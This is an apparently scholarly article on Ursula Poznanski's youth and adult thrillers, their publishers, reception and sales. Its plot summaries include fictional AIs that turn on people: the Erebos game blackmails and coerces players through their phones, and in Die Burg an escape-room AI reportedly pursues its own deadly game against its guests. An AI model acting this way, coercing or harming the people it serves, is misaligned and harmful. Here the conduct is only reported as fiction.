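In *Fremd*, a woman alone at home finds a man in front of her who says he is her partner. She has never seen him before, and nothing in the house suggests that anyone lives there with her. The man has come home to a wife who takes him for a burglar. Each thinks the other is mad and begins to doubt their own sanity. Both are in mortal danger and can survive only if they trust each other.

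On its page for the paperback of *Fremd*, Rowohlt promises "two star authors" and "two perspectives" without saying who wrote which. The obvious guess is that Poznanski wrote the woman and Strobel the man. That would suit the story, because each writer could make one character convincing and the reader, who knows both sides, would still have no idea whom to believe. Publishers in six countries bought the rights, including St. Martin's Press in the United States. Poznanski and Strobel wrote two more thrillers together, *Anonym* (2016) and *Invisible* (2018).

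### How different are the two kinds of book?

Scholars call it crosswriting when one author writes for both young and adult readers. Jana Mikota uses the term in her chapter for Lison and Standke, which considers Poznanski's youth thrillers and crime novels together. This makes sense, because the two groups share a lot of material. *Erebos*, *Saeculum* and *Fünf* each centre on a game with dangerous rules. *Layers*, *Aquila* and *Fremd* all begin with people who can't rely on their memory or can't make sense of what is in front of them. Poznanski also wrote about the internet for adults, in *Blinde Vögel*, which features poets on Facebook.

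The youth thrillers and the adult crime novels differ mainly in who has to deal with the crime. Beatrice Kaspary investigates because it is her job, and she has a colleague, a police force and a private life that continues from one book to the next. The teenagers get into trouble by accident or out of curiosity, and they are often suspects. Outside the Eleria trilogy, each youth book from these years has a new hero. The adult books also seem more gruesome, if the severed hand and ears in *Fünf* are typical.

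Poznanski's remarks suggest that her books for teenagers and adults differ more in pace than in seriousness. She had long held that an author has the same tasks whatever the readers' age, and she thought teenagers would give up on a slow book sooner than adults. That would explain why adults can enjoy the youth thrillers without feeling talked down to. A reviewer for the German radio station WDR 5 recommended *Thalamus* to both teenagers and adults, and Loewe said that her youth thrillers were most popular with teenagers but also very popular with adults.

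In October 2018, two months after *Thalamus* came out, Poznanski received the Österreichischer Krimipreis, Austria's prize for crime writing. By then she had won prizes for both picture books and thrillers. In 2019 she moved her adult novels to the publisher Knaur.

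## Knaur, the return of Erebos and novels about artificial intelligence, 2019 to 2026

Knaur, an imprint of the Munich publisher Droemer Knaur, has published a new thriller by Poznanski every year since 2019. It is unclear why she left Wunderlich. Her youth thrillers stayed with Loewe.

| Year | For teenagers (Loewe) | For adults (Knaur) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Erebos 2* | *Vanitas – Schwarz wie Erde* ("Black as Earth") |
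| 2020 | *Cryptos* | *Vanitas – Grau wie Asche* ("Grey as Ash") |
| 2021 | *Shelter* | *Vanitas – Rot wie Feuer* ("Red as Fire") |
| 2022 | none | *Stille blutet* ("Silence Bleeds") |
| 2023 | *Oracle* | *Böses Licht* ("Evil Light") |
| 2024 | *Scandor* | *Die Burg* ("The Castle") |
| 2025 | *Erebos 3* | *Teufels Tanz* ("Devil's Dance") |
| 2026 | *Canvas* | *Das Signal* ("The Signal") |

That makes 15 novels, as many as in the previous eight years, but now more of them are for adults (eight) than for teenagers (seven). She has written all the adult ones alone, without Strobel.

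### The adult thrillers

Carolin, the heroine of the three Vanitas novels, sells flowers at Vienna's Central Cemetery. She is in hiding after informing on a criminal gang for the police, and she exchanges messages with her contact in the language of flowers. The next series also takes place largely in Vienna and follows Fina Plank, a young detective in the city's murder squad. In *Stille blutet*, a television newsreader announces her own murder live on air and dies soon afterwards. *Böses Licht* begins with a corpse on the stage of the Burgtheater, Austria's national theatre. *Teufels Tanz* is the third Plank novel.

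*Das Signal*, which Knaur published on 2 February 2026, is a standalone novel. Viola Decker, an interior designer, has lost a leg in an accident in her wine cellar and can't remember how it happened. Her husband, Adam, keeps putting off the alterations that would let her move around their remote house, so she is stuck on the ground floor. Things disappear, and the carer he has hired seems to be there to watch her. Viola hides tiny GPS trackers around the house, then starts tracking Adam too and discovers that he has been lying to her.

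Lost memory and tracking also feature in *Layers*, *Aquila* and *Elanus*, but in *Das Signal* the person in danger does the tracking, with gadgets anybody can buy. In *Ursula Poznanski: Das Signal*, the book blog Tintenhain (2026) called the novel a real highlight and praised its claustrophobic atmosphere, adding that the blogger had not always been so convinced lately. The blog also lists another adult thriller, *Der Test* ("The Test"), for 2027.

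### Erebos on the phone

Poznanski returned to *Erebos* after nine years. Loewe Verlag's English page for *Erebos 2* gives the immense change in media as the reason for the sequel. It invites readers to imagine the harm the game could do through phones that are always online, and through Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. The page is advertising, but the reason is a good one. In 2010 the pupils had to pass round DVDs, and the program relied largely on its players to see and do things in the real world, whereas a phone already records where its owner is and whom he writes to.

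*Erebos 2* came out on 14 August 2019. Nick Dunmore, the hero of the first book, is now a student who earns money as a photographer in London. One day a familiar red E appears on his phone. When he ignores it, the game punishes him at once, using its control of the devices around him to interfere with his job, studies and relationship until he plays.

This reverses the threat in the first novel, where Nick badly wanted to stay in the game and the worst it could do to a player, at least at first, was to expel him. In the sequel he wants nothing to do with it but can't get out. The change makes the game more frightening but less seductive, and its seductiveness was a large part of what reviewers had liked about *Erebos*.

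Poznanski kept some of the game's seduction by adding a second hero, Derek. He is 16, as Nick was in the first book, and is only briefly suspicious when the red E appears on his phone. He is bullied at school and has difficulties at home, so the game feels like an ally. He realises almost too late that he has become one of its pieces. Derek also gave Loewe the teenage hero it still needed for new readers, because Nick has grown up along with the first readers of *Erebos*.

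*Erebos 3* followed on 14 August 2025, fifteen years after the original. The game draws Nick back in as the dark elf Sarius and sends him and his friends on a search without telling them what they are looking for or whose lives depend on it.

Maja Egli reviewed *Erebos 3* for a school-library magazine in Basel. She writes that the game now blackmails Nick by threatening his reputation as a photographer, for example with bad Google reviews. This threat is much pettier than the attempted murders of the first book, and probably more realistic for a self-employed photographer. Egli found both the game world and the real one darker than before and thought the game had lost some of its charm. She still considered the book as gripping as the first two, and advised reading those first because it often alludes to them.

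Loewe Verlag describes *Erebos 3* on its German page as an "AI thriller" for teenagers and others. It could fairly have called the first *Erebos* an AI thriller too, but the term would have meant much more to teenagers by 2025, when most of them had used a chatbot.

Foreign publishers have been slower to buy the series. Loewe Verlag lists the rights as sold in five languages (Bulgarian, Dutch, Hungarian, Ukrainian and Vietnamese), far fewer than for the first book. A third volume is hard to sell to a publisher that doesn't have the second, though the list may well grow.

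### From Cryptos to Canvas

Poznanski's other youth thrillers from these years share no characters with *Erebos*, but several also involve an invented world or a contest. In *Cryptos* (2020), which has both, climate change has made the Earth barely habitable, and most people spend their lives in virtual worlds. The heroine, Jana, designs them.

Ralf Schweikart interviewed Poznanski about the book for *Young Adult*, a page of reading tips from the Frankfurt Book Fair, and asked what drew her to such dismal futures. She said she didn't find them dismal. They gave her a lot of freedom to tell stories that hundreds of other authors hadn't already told, and she always tried to leave room for hope and solutions. Her point about other authors is a little surprising, since dystopias for teenagers had been common for years and she had written three herself. It makes more sense if she meant the particular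 technology in each book.

In the title of her chapter in Lison and Standke's volume, Miriam Seidler argues that *Cryptos* tells of climate change "without telling of climate change". The description fits, because everybody is indoors to escape the heat, but most of the adventure happens in places where Jana has designed the weather.

In *Shelter* (2021), a group of friends invent a conspiracy theory about aliens as a joke and lose control of it once strangers start to believe it. *Ursula Poznanski liest aus »Shelter« und gibt Tipps, wie man Bestseller schreibt* (Tischer, 2022) reports on a reading Poznanski gave from the novel in Kandern, in southern Baden. Tischer found her reading entertaining, but the writing advice she gave afterwards interested him more.

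*Oracle* (2023) is closer to fantasy. Its hero, Julian, perceives things that other people don't, and he wonders whether the oracles of the ancient world were like him. In their chapter for Lison and Standke, Markus Janka and Michael Stierstorfer compare the novel with prophecy in ancient mythology and read it as an expression of insecurity.

Loewe published *Scandor* on 14 August 2024. In the novel, a company called VeriTech wants to test a supposedly infallible lie detector, and a hundred people agree to wear it around the clock. Anyone who lies is out and must face their deepest fear. The last person left wins five million euros. The Goethe-Institut's review *Is the truth worth five million?* compares the contest to a battle royale, a type of computer game in which players drop out until one remains, and describes the novel as a test of its readers' morals too.

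*Canvas*, the sequel to *Cryptos*, came out in August 2026. Grabner (2026) describes the book's world in *Ursula Poznanskis „Canvas“*, a review for the Austrian newspaper *Kurier*. People live in capsules inside bare cells. Suits and masks simulate physical sensations, feed the body and remove its waste. Once a day, usually after falling asleep in a virtual world, people wake up in the real one, stretch their legs and go back as quickly as they can. Companies have replaced governments, and people who stay indoors earn "climate points" for luxuries such as ice cubes.

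Jana's newest world, Canvas, is a sort of job centre. People go there to apply for work that nobody wants but that makes the other worlds feel real. They can be a beggar, for instance, or a prisoner at the gallows in a main square, and they earn credit towards a pass to somewhere better. This seems a sharper idea than another beach or fantasy kingdom, because it gives the escape from a miserable life its own underclass. Jana also has to repair a Christmas world in which Wham's "Last Christmas" plays in an endless loop and has driven the inhabitants half mad.

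Grabner called the novel a climate thriller whose fiction isn't very far from present developments, and he found this both exciting and unsettling. He thought readers could follow it without knowing *Cryptos* and that it would make an excellent streaming series.

Loewe also published a graphic novel adaptation of the first book, by Christopher Tauber and Timo Grubing. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *„Cryptos“ bekommt Fortsetzung* (2026) described their version as dark and predicted that the pictures would open the story to a broad audience.

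### Die Burg

Poznanski treats AI most directly in *Die Burg*, a novel for adults that Knaur published in February 2024. Its description on Schweitzer Online advertises it as an "AI thriller" with a highly topical scenario.

Nevio, a billionaire famous enough to go by one name, has restored a half-ruined castle and filled the caves, crypts and dungeons underneath with screens. There are five separate tunnel systems, joined by crawlways. Visitors play an escape game, in which a group must solve puzzles to get out of a locked room. An AI invents a new game for each group, so the castle can be a medieval fortress one day and a vampire's home the next.

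In *Die Burg*, Poznanski introduces the system through Maxim Ascher, who owns five ordinary escape rooms and is heavily in debt. Nevio is paying him 70,000 euros to spend three days testing the castle. When the AI asks what he would like to play, Maxim requests vampires, a storm, medium difficulty, a high level of horror and a solution within an hour, then adds a frog to see what happens.

Ten minutes later the dungeon has become a tower room with a hurricane outside the windows. A dead woman lies on the floor, and frogs the size of pumpkins are eating her. Vampires arrive and set Maxim five riddles. For the last, he has to choose among fifteen keys hanging by the door. One vampire tells him "not the twelve and not the nine", so he ignores the keys with twelve or nine teeth. "Rain, not fire" means a key that is rusty rather than melted. His "naked mirror image" is a skull, which forms the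 handle of one of the remaining keys. He puts two fingers on that spot on the touchpad, and the door opens.

Most of the equipment is believable. Nevio explains that the screens are LED walls like those film-makers use instead of green backdrops, and that hidden nozzles can make it rain. The AI can also mix smells, including that of fresh blood. The monsters retreat when Maxim comes too close, because he would otherwise walk into a wall.

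At this point Maxim is afraid for his business, not of the AI, because anyone who has been to the castle will find his rooms shabby. He finds the riddles easy and nearly runs out of time only because he keeps looking at the scenery.

Other guests arrive for the trial: an influencer, a professor who is disgusted that Nevio has turned a historic castle into a fairground, and a man who brings a girlfriend he apparently met the night before. Nevio's staff lock up their phones to keep the project secret. The influencer may keep hers for filming, but it has no SIM card. When something goes wrong, these near-strangers will be underground with no easy way to call for help, in rooms where a program provides the scenery and puzzles.

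According to the publisher's summary, the AI has long since decided to play its own game, one without a happy ending. If the summary is accurate, this is the main difference from *Erebos*, where the program carries out the revenge of the man who built it and its victims can at least discover what he wanted. Nevio only wants people to enjoy themselves in his castle, so nobody there has a reason to look for a plan.

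### Her statements about AI

Poznanski told Schweikart in the *Cryptos* interview that she had a "very fundamental problem" with the idea of messages in novels, above all in books for young people. She prefers to raise questions, mostly ones she can't answer herself. A murderous AI is also useful to a thriller writer, whatever she thinks of real AI. *Die Burg* and *Erebos* therefore don't necessarily show that she is afraid of the technology.

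Her direct statements are a better guide, but few are on record. Lison and Standke interviewed her in December 2024 for their volume. They write in their introduction that she gives her view of the use of AI, which they list alongside her writing process, favourite places to write, sources of inspiration and work with Strobel. Since the other topics all concern writing, she was probably talking about AI as a tool for authors. Lison and Standke don't say in the introduction whether she approved of it.

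She returned to the subject in March 2025, on the last day of the Leipzig Book Fair. In *Ursula Poznanski über ihre Thriller »Die Burg« und »Teufels Tanz«*, Tischer (2025) says the podcast of that conversation covers her love of the fair, the two novels and her attitude to AI, but he does not describe that attitude. Since they discussed *Die Burg*, they may well have talked about the wider dangers of AI as well as its effects on writing and publishing, but his summary is no evidence of her views on those dangers.

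Loewe Verlag's German page for the *Erebos 2* paperback carries the line "Loewe-Bücher: garantiert ohne KI" (Loewe books: guaranteed without AI). The guarantee presumably concerns how the books are made, so it is consistent with Loewe's promotion of another volume in the series as an AI thriller. It is the publisher's promise about its whole list, not a statement of Poznanski's opinion.

### Sales and standing

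The best available figure for her total sales is still the four million German copies given by 4GAMECHANGERS. The festival's page is undated but probably from 2024 or 2025, so the figure may not include *Erebos 3* and is very unlikely to include *Canvas*. It also comes from a speaker's biography, which the author or her publisher usually supplies.

Her position on the *Spiegel* bestseller list, the weekly ranking German publishers care most about, is easier to check in principle. Loewe says that *Erebos 3* reached number one. It also calls *Cryptos* and *Scandor* *Spiegel* bestsellers without giving a position, which suggests they made the list but perhaps didn't reach the top. Reaching number one with the third part of a story that began in 2010 is impressive, because many of its first readers must have been about thirty by then.

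Academics have become interested too. Lison and Standke's volume, *Ursula Poznanski – Erzählen am Puls der Zeit* (roughly, "Storytelling with a Finger on the Pulse"), came out in Trier in 2025 as number 13 in a series on teaching contemporary German literature. It has 14 essays besides the introduction and the interview. Five of them are mainly about the first *Erebos*, so scholars still focus on the book that made her famous. Much of the interest comes from people who train teachers, which isn't quite the same as recognition from literary critics.

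The editors' remark that her subjects seem a step ahead of technology was barely true of *Elanus* and is true of only some of her later novels.

*Cryptos* appeared in August 2020, some 14 months before Facebook renamed itself Meta and announced that the future lay in virtual worlds. The idea was already familiar by then. The American novelist Ernest Cline had sent people from a ruined Earth into a virtual one in *Ready Player One* (2011), and shops had been selling virtual-reality headsets for several years. The capsules in Poznanski's novel, which feed and clean their occupants, have not yet been built.

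*Die Burg* is better as a prediction. When it came out, ChatGPT was over a year old, programs that made pictures from a few words were common, and film studios were already using LED walls. But nobody could yet type in "vampires, storm, frog" and walk around in the result. Poznanski was about 18 months ahead of Google DeepMind, which presented Genie 3, a model that turns a written description into a world the user can explore, in August 2025. Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes.
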